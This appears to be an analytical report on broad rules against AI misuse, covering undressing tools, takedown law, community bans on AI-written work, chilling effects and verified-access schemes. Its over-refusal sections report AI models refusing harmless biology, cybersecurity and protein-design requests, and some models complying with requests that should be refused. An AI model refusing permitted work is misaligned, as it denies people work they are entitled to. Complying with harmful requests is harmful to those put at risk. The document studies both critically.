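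A ban on dedicated tools misses general-purpose ones. In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to undress women in photographs posted there. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. Grok also writes code and answers questions, so a law against tools designed for undressing people might not cover it, while a law against any tool that can be used that way would cover nearly every AI image editor. The European exception for safeguards is a sensible way around this problem. Regulators must then test how well the safeguards work, but they can do that without knowing a user's intentions.

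### Where the undressing sites went

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing sites that together had more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year. By June 2025, ten of the sites had gone offline or stopped serving California, and one operator had agreed to pay $100,000. This is a good result for a single city, though people in California can still reach a site that only blocks the state if they disguise their location.

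After Australia's online safety regulator took action in 2025, a company behind several popular undressing services withdrew them from the country, where they had been receiving about 100,000 visits a month. The company did not have to close the services elsewhere.

Meta sued the company behind the CrushAI app in June 2025, after the company had repeatedly got advertisements past Meta's reviewers. Meta said such advertisers used innocent-looking pictures and set up new web addresses when it blocked the old ones.

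Traffic figures give a rough idea of the total effect. The research company Graphika counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 undressing services in September 2023. In mid-2025, the publication Indicator found 85 such sites with an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. The two lists contain different sites, so the lower figure may not be a real decline, but the business clearly survived two years of lawsuits and removals. Indicator also found that most of the 85 sites used Amazon for hosting or content delivery and that many let people sign in with a Google account, services that both companies could withdraw without a new law.

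Both figures predate the British and European bans on tools, so they can't show how well those bans work. They also exclude people who run an open-weight image model at home, whom a ban on websites doesn't affect.

### The 48-hour removal duty

The US Congress tried to limit the damage after an image appears. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish real or AI-made intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these duties.

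As written, the removal duty covers only images published without consent, but a platform usually can't establish in 48 hours whether the person in a picture agreed to its publication, or even whether the person complaining is the one shown. The request must include a signature and a statement of good faith, and someone who wants a rival's lawful picture removed can supply both.

The penalties make removal the safer choice. Suppose a platform thinks a request has a 10% chance of being genuine. Wrongly leaving the picture up could bring a civil penalty of about $53,000, so the expected cost is about $5,300. Removing it risks almost nothing, because the Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith. A company that wants to save money will therefore remove the picture without much investigation, and the duty will work like a much broader rule.

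How often this happens is still unknown after the first months of enforcement, because the Act does not require platforms to report how many requests they receive or how many removals they later reverse. Copyright law has a similar removal system and offers an indirect comparison. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield examined a large sample of mostly automated copyright requests and found that nearly 30% were of questionable validity. People who ask for the removal of their own nude pictures probably make fewer mistakes than copyright software. However, copyright law lets the person who posted the material file a counter-notice, a procedure the Take It Down Act lacks.

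Quick removal helps victims because copies spread within hours. Congress could keep the deadline and still reduce wrongful removals by letting the person who posted a picture appeal afterwards and by penalising knowingly false requests. Neither change would require a platform to verify consent before removing a picture.

### AI-written answers, code and papers

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the programming site Stack Overflow banned answers written with it. Its moderators said the answers were often wrong but looked plausible, and that people were posting too many for volunteers to check. If a user can generate an answer in one minute and an expert needs ten minutes to check it, one careless user can keep ten experts busy. Some users checked their answers carefully, but moderators could not identify those answers without checking them again.

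Other bodies have since banned or restricted AI-written work for similar reasons.

| Body | What it refuses | Main reason | How it enforces the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow, 2022 | AI-written answers | Too many plausible errors to check | Moderators look for agreed signs of AI use |
| Gentoo, April 2024 | Any contribution made with AI assistance | Copyright, quality and ethics | Contributors' honesty |
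| NetBSD, May 2024 | AI-written code without written approval | Uncertain copyright | Developers' honesty and approval by the core team |
| arXiv, October 2025 | Computer science reviews and position papers that have not passed peer review | Too many weak papers | Authors supply proof of acceptance |
| English Wikipedia, March 2026 | Articles that AI has written or rewritten | AI text often breaks content policies | Editors look for visible signs and check sources |

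Good evidence supported Stack Overflow's concern at the time. Samia Kabir and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 517 questions from the site and found errors in 52% of its answers. People who compared the answers often overlooked the errors. Current models make far fewer programming mistakes than the early model tested, so the quality argument for the ban is now much weaker.

Enforcing the ban caused more trouble than the ban did. In May 2023 the company that owns Stack Overflow told its volunteer moderators to stop suspending people on suspicion of AI use, because it believed that they and their detectors were accusing too many innocent users. Many moderators went on strike, and the dispute ended in August with an agreement on which signs of AI use they could rely on. The ban remained but did not keep people on the site. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity on Stack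 Overflow fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The likely reason is that people began asking ChatGPT instead, which no rule about answers could prevent.

The free operating system projects Gentoo and NetBSD have a reason for restricting AI-written code that would still apply if models improved. A language model learns from code under many licences and sometimes reproduces parts of it. A programmer who submits the model's output can test whether it works but may have no way to find out whether it copies someone else's program. Punishing dishonesty would not solve this problem, because even an honest contributor may not know whether the code is copied.

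NetBSD presumes that AI-written code is "tainted" but lets its core team approve exceptions in writing. Gentoo's wider ban covers anything made with AI assistance, though its council promised to reconsider if someone presents a tool without the copyright, ethical and quality problems. Neither project can reliably detect a violation. Michał Górny, who proposed Gentoo's rule, has said its main purpose is to make clear what is acceptable and ask contributors to respect those limits. This may work fairly well among a few hundred developers who know each other, but nobody has measured compliance.

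arXiv, a free archive where scientists post papers before publication, chose a rule that doesn't require anyone to detect AI. Its computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them little more than annotated lists of references, and its moderators lacked the time to find the good ones. It now accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them. arXiv described this as stricter enforcement of an existing policy, since it had only ever accepted such papers at its moderators' discretion. Checking a proof of acceptance takes a minute. But the rule also excludes a careful survey that someone wrote entirely by hand, and it does nothing about careless research papers, which AI can help to write just as easily.

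arXiv has since added a penalty for visible carelessness. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors whose papers contained clear proof of unchecked AI text, such as invented references, would face a one-year ban. A reader can verify that a reference doesn't exist without knowing who or what wrote it.

Wikipedia's editors began with a narrow rule and broadened it later. In August 2025 they allowed administrators to quickly delete new pages with obvious signs of unreviewed AI text, such as invented sources or a chatbot's reply to its user. In March 2026 they banned AI-written articles more broadly, with exceptions for copy-editing one's own text and for translation. Creston Brooks, Samuel Eggert and Denis Peskoff had earlier estimated that about 5% of new English articles in August 2024 contained substantial AI-written text. There is no comparable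 figure yet to show whether the ban has reduced that share.

The copy-editing exception raises the same problem Saha and colleagues found in conference reviews, where detectors sometimes mistook permitted polishing for forbidden writing. Wikipedia's policy partly addresses this by warning editors not to punish someone for style alone, since some people naturally write like a chatbot. Among editors who break the rule, those who invent sources are therefore much more likely to be penalized than those who use AI carefully.

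### A house rule is not a state ban

A programmer whom Gentoo turns away can offer the same code to another project or publish it on a personal page, whereas someone who breaks South Korea's election law can go to prison. A private body's rule therefore usually causes a much smaller loss of lawful use under premise 4, and the body can justify the rule with weaker evidence. The body also suffers much of the harm itself if it turns away good work.

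American constitutional law also treats government and private rules differently. The First Amendment restricts the government, so Wikipedia may refuse every AI-written article for efficiency, but Hawaii could not justify its restriction on election deepfakes that way. A private body can also change its mind quickly. NetBSD's core team can approve a contribution by email, whereas Brazil's parties had to wait mid-campaign for a court to define a deepfake.

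A journal's or archive's ban differs less from a law when people have no comparable place to publish. A computer scientist can post a survey on another archive, but many colleagues look only at arXiv. A student whose paper hasn't been accepted at a conference may have to wait months while better-known researchers circulate their work through personal contacts. If every major journal and archive adopted the same ban, it would affect a scientist's career almost as much as a law would, and the scientist would have no right to challenge it in court.

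## Lawful activity lost to broad rules

When arXiv rejects a careful survey, its author can at least show people the rejected paper. Another researcher may hold back an ordinary research paper that arXiv would have accepted, for fear that a moderator will class it as a survey, and nobody else ever sees that paper.

Testing premise 4, that the harm averted exceeds the lawful use lost, requires counting two kinds of loss. A broad rule prevents some harmless acts by forbidding them, and its makers can often estimate how many. It may also deter people from acts it doesn't forbid, and only this second loss is a chilling effect. The Americans who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 were affected in this second way, since the government's order covered only foreign nationals.

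### When a lawful act is not worth the risk

Someone who weighs up the risks goes ahead with a lawful act only if

v > p × F

Here v is what the act is worth to them, p is the chance that an authority wrongly punishes them for it, and F is the penalty. Kaplow's *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior* uses the same condition but splits p into the chance that an authority examines the act and the chance that it then reaches the wrong answer.

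Suppose a student writes a free, lawful photo editor in a state that fines the makers of undressing tools $500,000. Releasing it is worth $3,000 to the student, perhaps because it would help with finding a job. If the chance of an investigation is 2% and an investigator would wrongly condemn the program one time in ten, the chance of a wrongful fine is 0.2% and the expected fine is $1,000, so the student releases the program. If the law is so vague that the investigator would get it wrong four times in ten, the expected fine rises to $4,000 and the student keeps the program private. The student's calculation leaves out the loss to people who would have used it.

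A clear broad rule may frighten fewer people than a vague narrow one, because anyone plainly outside it has almost no chance of being wrongly fined. Suppose 1,000 harmless programs are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their makers, spread evenly over that range. A clear broad rule forbids 100 of them, with a typical mix of values, and the other makers have nothing to fear. A vague narrow rule forbids none of them, but every maker faces a 1% chance of a wrongful fine.

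| Rule | p × F for a lawful program | Harmless programs lost | Value lost to their makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and broad | About $0 | 100 | $100,000 |
| Vague and narrow, $50,000 fine | $500 | 250 | $62,500 |
| Vague and narrow, $100,000 fine | $1,000 | 500 | $250,000 |

With the smaller fine, the vague rule eliminates more programs than the broad one but less total value, because people who fear a fine abandon the least valuable programs first, while the broad rule bans valuable and trivial ones alike. With the larger fine, the vague rule eliminates both more programs and more value.

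California's AB 2839 had this fault, because the state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered Christopher Kohls's parody. A cautious parodist therefore had little reason to assume that p was near zero. A campaigner who uses an obvious cartoon in South Korea has much less to worry about, because South Korea's ban covers only realistic material.

Even a clearly worded rule can deter lawful activity if officials get the facts wrong. The best detector in Yu and colleagues' test wrongly flagged 1.6% of genuine photographs. If a court enforced a ban on AI images by relying on that detector alone, a photographer who had never used AI would face a probability p of up to 1.6% of being wrongly fined. At South Korea's minimum fine of about $7,000, the expected fine, p × F, would be up to $112 for each picture, enough to put off someone with little to gain from publishing it.

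### Which mistakes the law should risk

*Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (Schauer, 1978), the leading legal account of chilling, distinguishes the "benign deterrence" of conduct the law may punish from the "invidious chilling" of conduct it protects. Chilling happens because courts make mistakes. Even people who know their conduct is lawful have to consider that a court may decide otherwise, and that defending themselves will take time and money.

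The Supreme Court described this problem in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). Alabama's libel law made critics of public officials guarantee the truth of what they said. The Court thought critics would hold back even true statements because they doubted they could prove them. It therefore required officials who sue to show that the critic knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

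A legislature that creates a proxy crime removes an element that is hard to prove, but in *Sullivan* the Court added one. Schauer defended adding it in speech cases because he thought speech so valuable that the law should prefer to let some harmful statements go unpunished. People who make deliberately overbroad rules would rather restrict some harmless activity than let harmful activity through. That preference may be reasonable for a weapon component, but Schauer's argument makes it hard to defend for a political video.

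Kaplow asks how strong the evidence should be before an authority punishes anyone, leaving aside the special value of speech. Civil courts usually ask whether the defendant more likely than not committed the harmful act. Kaplow objects that this test ignores how harmful the act is, and argues that the best standard balances the harm that a little more deterrence would prevent against the harmless acts it would discourage.

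Suppose a regulator starts to accept weaker evidence and so deters 20 more harmful acts. Each would have done 100 units of harm and brought the offender 40 units of benefit, so preventing each one gains society 60, for a total of 1,200. The weaker standard also deters 100 harmless acts worth 15 each, a loss of 1,500, so the change leaves society worse off. If each harmful act did 200 units of harm instead, the gain would be 3,200 and the change would be worthwhile.

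Dropping an element of an offence has much the same effect as accepting weaker evidence of that element. Kaplow points out that an authority can also deter people by investigating more often, which takes more money but discourages less lawful activity. This is a good argument against a broad rule if the government wants it only because it has too few inspectors, but it doesn't help where an investigation would not reveal what someone meant to do.

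### What Wikipedia's readers did in 2013

Most of this is theory, and acts that people gave up are hard to measure. One of the best-known attempts is Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016). In June 2013, newspapers began to publish documents leaked by Edward Snowden that revealed the US government's mass surveillance of the internet. Penney used a list of terrorism keywords from the Department of Homeland Security to choose 48 English Wikipedia articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, and tracked their traffic from January 2012 to August 2014. People viewed the articles more than 81 million times in those 32 months.

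Average monthly views were about 19% lower after the leaks than before. Comparing averages can mislead if traffic was already falling, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, and measured the gap between them. The gap was about 30% of monthly views. A few articles distorted the trends, especially the one on Hamas, which drew many readers during the fighting in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. Penney therefore also compared 30 terrorism articles with articles less likely to worry readers.

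| English Wikipedia articles | Sudden change in views, June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 on terrorism | −26% |
| Domestic security agencies | −19%, not statistically significant |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges | −2%, not statistically significant |
| All articles | −15% |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the comparison. Traffic to the terrorism articles fell by 11 percentage points more than traffic to Wikipedia as a whole, but by 24 points more than traffic to the articles on infrastructure. The drop for the security agencies also shrank to 7% when Penney corrected for the correlation between one month's traffic and the next month's.

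The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, praises the care of Penney's study but notes that it counted only desktop views while people were gradually switching to phones. That switch would explain a slow decline better than a sudden one. Penney also had no true control group and could not tell whether readers had found the same information elsewhere.

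Other studies from the period, which Penney reviews, found smaller or shorter effects. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms. Sören Preibusch examined searches on Bing and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its user's identity, and found that people changed their behaviour only briefly. Together, the studies make it likely that the leaks put some people off lawful reading, but they don't show how many people or for how long.

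They also concern surveillance, not bans. Nobody faced prosecution for reading an encyclopedia, so p × F was close to zero and the formula predicts almost no change. Penney's later article, *Understanding Chilling Effects* (2022), argues that the formula describes people badly. Many don't know the law, and experiments suggest that they seldom weigh risks against benefits in this way. Penney thinks they mostly follow what they take to be the social norm, particularly when they feel watched or unsure.

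If Penney is right, a clear broad rule may lose part of its advantage over a vague one, because people respond to the p they imagine. Someone who has heard only that "deepfakes are illegal before elections" may give up a harmless cartoon too. The formula probably works better for companies, which have lawyers to tell them what the rule prohibits.

### Products that companies keep out of Europe

Companies sometimes say that the law has made them withhold an AI product from a whole region. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it did not license them to people living in the European Union or companies based there, although Europeans could use products that others had built with them. Meta had announced a similar restriction in 2024 and blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

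No European law had banned these models, so if Meta's explanation was true, this was a chilling effect. But Meta was also campaigning for looser European rules on training data and could use the withheld models as an argument. At about the same time, Mistral and Alibaba offered open-weight models in Europe that could read images. The legal risk evidently did not deter every company, and European developers had alternatives, so they lost less than the full value of Llama 4.

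In autumn 2025, Apple withheld a speech translation feature for its AirPods earphones from European customers because a competition law would have required it to open such features to rival devices. It released the feature there in December after some extra engineering. The law caused the delay, but this was mostly not a chilling effect, because Apple knew fairly well what the law demanded and needed time to comply.

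Evidence from individual researchers is thinner. In a 2016 survey for the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 60% of security researchers cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a software maker to disclose a flaw. In 2024, more than 350 people signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent safety testers, who feared losing their accounts or being sued for breaking the companies' terms of use. The survey and letter show that the worry is common, but not how many projects people dropped because of it. The survey is also too old to describe AI developers in 2026.

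### When a company blocks a whole topic

AI companies make their own broad rules when they block a subject because they can't tell why someone is asking about it. Researchers call the result over-refusal. The loss is mainly direct, because the filter stops the request itself. There is also a chilling effect if users stop asking permitted questions for fear of losing their accounts.

Some over-refusal comes from faults in training. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) traces part of it to the refusals used as training examples, which usually contain a sentence declining the request and an explanation of the reason. In its experiments, models trained on the explanations alone refused fewer harmless requests and seldom became less safe. This overbreadth resembles careless drafting, and a developer can reduce it without learning more about the user.

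Anthropic deliberately makes its biology and cybersecurity filters broad. It chose "a wider safety margin" for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking than its predecessor, Fable 5, and it expected the filters to keep blocking some benign uses. They still block fewer benign uses than Fable 5's filters did at launch. Anthropic says its models rarely refuse harmless requests outside such fields, and that Claude Opus 5 is among the recent models that refuse them least often.

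*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions from the testing company Vals AI. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, it refused about 35% of the tasks, and some science questions triggered the filters. Another safeguard limits how much the model helps with building advanced language models. In an explanation quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic says it worries about speeding up developers who may lack adequate safeguards. Anthropic can't easily tell which developers have them, so it restricts the subject.

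Refusal rates for harmless requests vary widely with the model and the test. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave six current models nearly 6,000 harmless prompts in August 2026, most of them from tests made up of prompts that only look dangerous. The models refused very few of the prompts in the older tests. Models can refuse requests from specialists much more often.

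The most detailed comparison for scientists is *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), which tested 19 models on 141 requests for help with protein design. The requests came in sets of three that differed mainly in the protein. One request in a set might involve a human protein that cancer drugs target, another a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third a bacterial toxin. Every request had a plausible research purpose. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%.

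Kimi K2.6 refused the most overall, at 94.9%. Even if it refused every request in the two riskier groups, it must have refused about 85% of the harmless ones to reach that figure. Grok 4.20 refused at most about 21% of the harmless requests, because its refusal rate was 78.7 percentage points higher for the riskiest group than for the harmless group.

Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 requests that any careful model should refuse and tried each one five times on each model. Grok, Kimi, GPT-5.5 and all four Claude models refused every time. Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 each refused only once in 75 attempts. A low refusal rate can therefore mean that a model distinguishes harmful requests from legitimate ones, or that it rarely refuses even harmful ones.

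Grok's result suggests that some companies block more than they have to. But it doesn't show that Grok can recognise a dishonest user, because the requests varied the protein, not the person asking. A student and a poisoner who asked about the same toxin in the same words would get the same answer. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and had met such refusals in their own work, so they have a reason to want fewer of them.

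The harm a refusal does depends on what happens after it. Fable 5 passes many blocked requests to an older model, so the user loses only the difference in capability between the two models. But a refusal may stop an automated research project altogether. If a project has ten steps, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrongly refused, and any refusal stops it, the project will fail about 40% of the time.

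The loss also depends on what the company would have done without the filters. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, puts the filters' effect at about 5% of an ordinary user's requests and accepts that the great majority of requests aren't malicious. It argues that without the filters, Anthropic would not have released the model to the public, so the user would have had the older model all the time. This defence is fair if the filters were the condition for release, which only Anthropic knows.

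### How far to trust the evidence

Companies have reason to exaggerate how much a rule they dislike deters them, and to play down how much the filters on the models they sell block. One way to check a company's complaint about a law is to see what its competitors do under the same law, as with Meta. A filter's effects are easier to check than those of most laws, because the company has a record of every blocked request and could let outsiders judge a random sample.

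In a survey by the writers' organisation PEN America after the Snowden leaks, 28% of writers said they had cut back on or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance. But Penney's 2016 article notes that people tend to overstate their concern for privacy compared with what they do. Survey answers are therefore weaker evidence than a fall in traffic, although traffic figures don't show why people stayed away.

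The harm that broad rules prevent is as hard to observe as the lawful work they deter, as defenders of these rules can point out. Nobody can count the attacks a filter stopped or the papers researchers did not write. This uncertainty favours neither side. If neither quantity is known, premise 4 remains unproven, and anyone who supports the rule anyway is relying on a judgement about how bad the worst harm could be.

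Norton (2025), in *Fear and Free Speech*, points out that people who fear that a speaker will harm them often speak less, or differently. A woman who finds sexual deepfakes of herself online may well stop posting photographs or leave a public job. A fair account of a ban on undressing apps has to weigh her lost speech against the lawful pictures that platforms wrongly remove.

### Who bears the cost

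Large companies can often pay to reduce their legal risk. Suppose releasing a tool carries a 2% chance of a wrongful $1 million penalty, and a $20,000 legal opinion would cut that chance to 0.1%. For a hobbyist with one tool, the expected penalty is $20,000 without the opinion. With it, the fee and the remaining expected penalty total $21,000. A company with ten similar tools can use the same opinion for all of them, which lowers the total to $3,000 per tool. If each tool is worth $5,000 to its maker, the company will release all ten and the hobbyist will release nothing.

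A revenue test like California's exempts small developers from some duties, but it doesn't help people who depend on a large developer's product. A biologist whose university has approved only one AI service can't simply switch when that service refuses. Someone who wants to misuse a model can try Mistral Large 3 or DeepSeek V3.2, which refused almost nothing in Weidener and colleagues' test. One company's filter is therefore likely to burden honest users disproportionately.

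An average refusal rate understates the loss to people with unusual but lawful needs. If a filter blocks 5% of all requests, a novelist may never notice it, but someone who studies toxins or repairs hospital networks may be blocked every day. Both fields include defensive work, so some of the blocked work would have prevented harm.

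## Narrower rules and what they need

If a filter blocked a toxicologist's question, the toxicologist could show the company a passport and a university contract. If the company could check them quickly, it would have less reason to block the whole subject. Premise 5 is that no narrower rule officials can enforce does as well as the broad one, and it is false wherever a check like this works.

In the enforcement model, K is the extra cost of finding a violation of the precise rule. The example about harmful users assumed that one user in five was harmless, that an enforcer gained 8 from each proven violation, and that proving one in court cost 2. The ban did better when K was 5, but the precise rule does better when K is below 4. If the enforcer gains only 4 from each proven violation, the precise rule does better only when K is below about 1.3.

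Some narrower rules lower K by making a hidden fact checkable. Others shift the work of checking to someone who can do it more easily, or limit what the broad rule takes away while K is still high.

### Proving who is asking

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that a company detect questions that are harmless or dangerous depending on who asks, verify facts about the user and then decide whether to answer. One check can cover thousands of questions. If a check costs $50 and the user asks 1,000 sensitive questions a year, it adds five cents to each, far less than investigating every question separately would cost.

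Anthropic and OpenAI both run schemes like this for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models "block most cyber work", and approved users get looser filters.

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking whether a flaw is real | Identity check, secure login |
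| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Evidence of testing work, staff background checks, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations | Test attacks on power grids, flight systems and bank transfer networks | Review with the US government, at most 25 users |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models | For individuals, an identity check and a physical security key |
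| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised testing, specialised cyber models | Separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the evidence a testing firm can offer for Red Team Access, such as an accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference, so a skilled tester who founded a company last month would not qualify.

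These checks establish who someone is and what they have done before, but they don't prove intent. They make some intentions less likely and give the company someone to hold responsible. They can also make lying easier to notice. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who hid their location and obscured the purpose of their work. Anthropic removed them because of the concealment, without knowing whether they wanted to make a weapon.

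Suppose a million people want help with software flaws and 100 of them are attackers. An identity scheme keeps out 90 of the attackers but also turns away a tenth of the honest users, so about 900,000 honest users and ten attackers get access. If access is worth $100 a year to each honest user, the total benefit is about $90 million, and the scheme is better than blocking everyone unless the average admitted attacker does more than $9 million of damage. Many intrusions do less than that, but a pandemic would do far more, which is a good reason for stricter checks in biology than in most cybersecurity work.

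### Errors, delays and people who can't qualify

Neither company appears to have published an error rate. In an earlier help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic said it expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly". It now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, but says Red Team reviews are taking longer because of high demand. A hospital under attack can't wait even two days, though a two-week wait may not matter to a firm planning next year's tests.

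OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and took Daybreak Blue away from the people affected. It apologised and told them to apply again, but didn't promise to approve them. Applicants can do little about a refusal, because OpenAI's support staff can't override it or explain the checks behind it. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher complained of being refused even though the identity check had succeeded. Anthropic had approved the same person instantly. This is only one complaint, so it doesn't show how common such refusals are.

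Some honest applicants can't qualify, whatever evidence they bring. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, and also considers whether someone could compel an applicant to hand over access. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, so even a careful defender can be excluded because of their country. Location is again used as a proxy for intent, much as it was in the chip rule.

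Governments can also decide who counts as trusted. In June 2026 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes high demand for a place in the administration's trusted partner programme. If officials don't explain their criteria, honest companies won't know what to prove, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are favouring their friends.

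### Sorting biology questions before checking biologists

A company can sometimes narrow a filter without learning anything more about its users. Anthropic did this with Fable 5's biology filter, which at launch sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company later rewrote the rules the filter learns from, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model. Most of the earlier blocks had therefore come from a crude filter, and the company could remove them without verifying users' identities.

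The August update still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, where the same work can help produce a cure or a weapon. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating parts of a snake venom that makes blood pressure crash. Anthropic has since introduced a verification programme for life scientists.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* accepts applications only from organisations, whose research purpose must fit their institutional mission. The customer must also cover OpenAI's costs if a use that breaks the terms harms someone else. A university's lawyers might reject that clause even if its scientists pass every check, and an independent biologist can't apply. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial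 aims.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) summarises a proposal by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. They would make the checks stricter for riskier tools and weigh security against fair access for legitimate researchers. An unaffiliated biologist could then at least use the less dangerous tools.

### Age checks in place of a ban

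In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that relies on age checks rather than a ban. The law requires commercial websites to verify visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. Texas may keep such material from children but not from adults, and a website can't tell them apart without checking.

Clarence Thomas, writing for six justices, reasoned that the power to keep children out includes the power to verify age. Adults can still see the material after proving their age, so he considered the burden on them incidental. He therefore applied a more lenient test than strict scrutiny, which bans on lawful speech usually face. He said two earlier internet cases were different because those laws had banned the speech and offered age checks only as a defence.

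Justice Elena Kagan replied that "[t]he First Amendment prevents making speech hard, as well as banning it outright". She would have made Texas show that it had limited no more adult speech than necessary, though she did not say that Texas would fail. She objected partly because adults have to give a website operator identifying information connected to their viewing habits. The operator might sell that information, lose it to hackers or have to surrender it under a subpoena.

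The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objects that a website may keep a copy of an uploaded ID, whereas a shopkeeper glances at the card and hands it back. Some adults have no photo ID. Websites that can't afford the checks may block everyone in the state, in which case the narrower rule becomes a ban for their adult visitors. People can also avoid the checks by disguising their location or visiting foreign sites that ignore the law. An independent checking service that told the website only that a visitor was over 18 would reduce the privacy problem, but people would have to trust the service to delete their documents.

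The ruling in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* gives limited support to identity checks for AI. A passport proves someone's age but not what they plan to do with a list of software flaws. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case also argues that the ruling's reasoning can't extend beyond sexual material, because no other kind of speech is protected for adults but not for children.

### Chips that report on themselves

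Hardware attestation would let an inspector verify facts about a chip's work without seeing the owner's data. The chip uses a built-in secret key to sign a report on the software it is running, and the inspector checks the signature. This could reduce the conflict between verification and trade secrets. Ansari rated the readiness of this and other hardware measures in April 2026.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness | Main weakness |
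|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing records | How many chips a customer rented, and for how long | Usable now | Misses privately owned chips |
| Physical inspection | What equipment is in a building | Usable now | Takes many inspectors and isn't continuous |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Who is renting | Needs engineering | Customers can split work between companies |
| Timed replies from a chip | Roughly where the chip is | Needs engineering | Doesn't show who is using it |
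| Signed reports on the software | Which program ran | Needs research | Doesn't yet work across many chips |
| Counter on the chip | How many operations it performed | Needs research | No working prototype |

The location check relies on the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a chip a challenge and gets the signed answer within two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow answer proves little, because the network may just be busy. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

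This would make it much harder to hide smuggled chips, but the Chinese engineers who trained a model in a rented Malaysian data centre would have passed the check.

Signed reports are further from use. Nvidia's H100 can already produce them, but Ansari judged that the feature did not work across several chips at once, and the largest training runs use thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly broken similar protections on Intel's processors. Ansari thinks inspectors would only need to detect tampering, not prevent it. Owners of older chips would still need new ones to take part, and some governments would refuse hardware that a foreign power could monitor or switch off.

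Attestation could lower K a lot for rules about where chips are or how much computation they do. It would lower K much less for rules about purpose, because people can repurpose a model later.

### Permission for named testers

British law bans AI-made sexual images of children without a general exception for safety testing. A developer that tested whether its model could produce them therefore risked committing a crime if the model produced one.

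In November 2025 the government proposed a narrow exemption. Parliament accepted both an allowance for authorised testing and the offence covering image-generating tools. The plan lets ministers authorise particular AI developers and child-protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models, while the ban still applies to everyone else. The government also promised safeguards for handling the images and for the testers' welfare.

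The exemption avoids the problem of hidden intent because the police can check a list of names, and K is close to zero for anyone on it. But even after the law passes, developers face the same legal risk as before until ministers set the conditions and authorise testers. It is unclear whether they have authorised anyone yet.

A list also leaves people out, because a university researcher or the volunteer maintainer of an open model may find it harder to get authorisation than a large company. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, wanted testing to be compulsory because a careless developer can choose not to apply. If someone retrains an open-weight model after it passes, the test result may no longer be valid.

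### A safe harbour for open models

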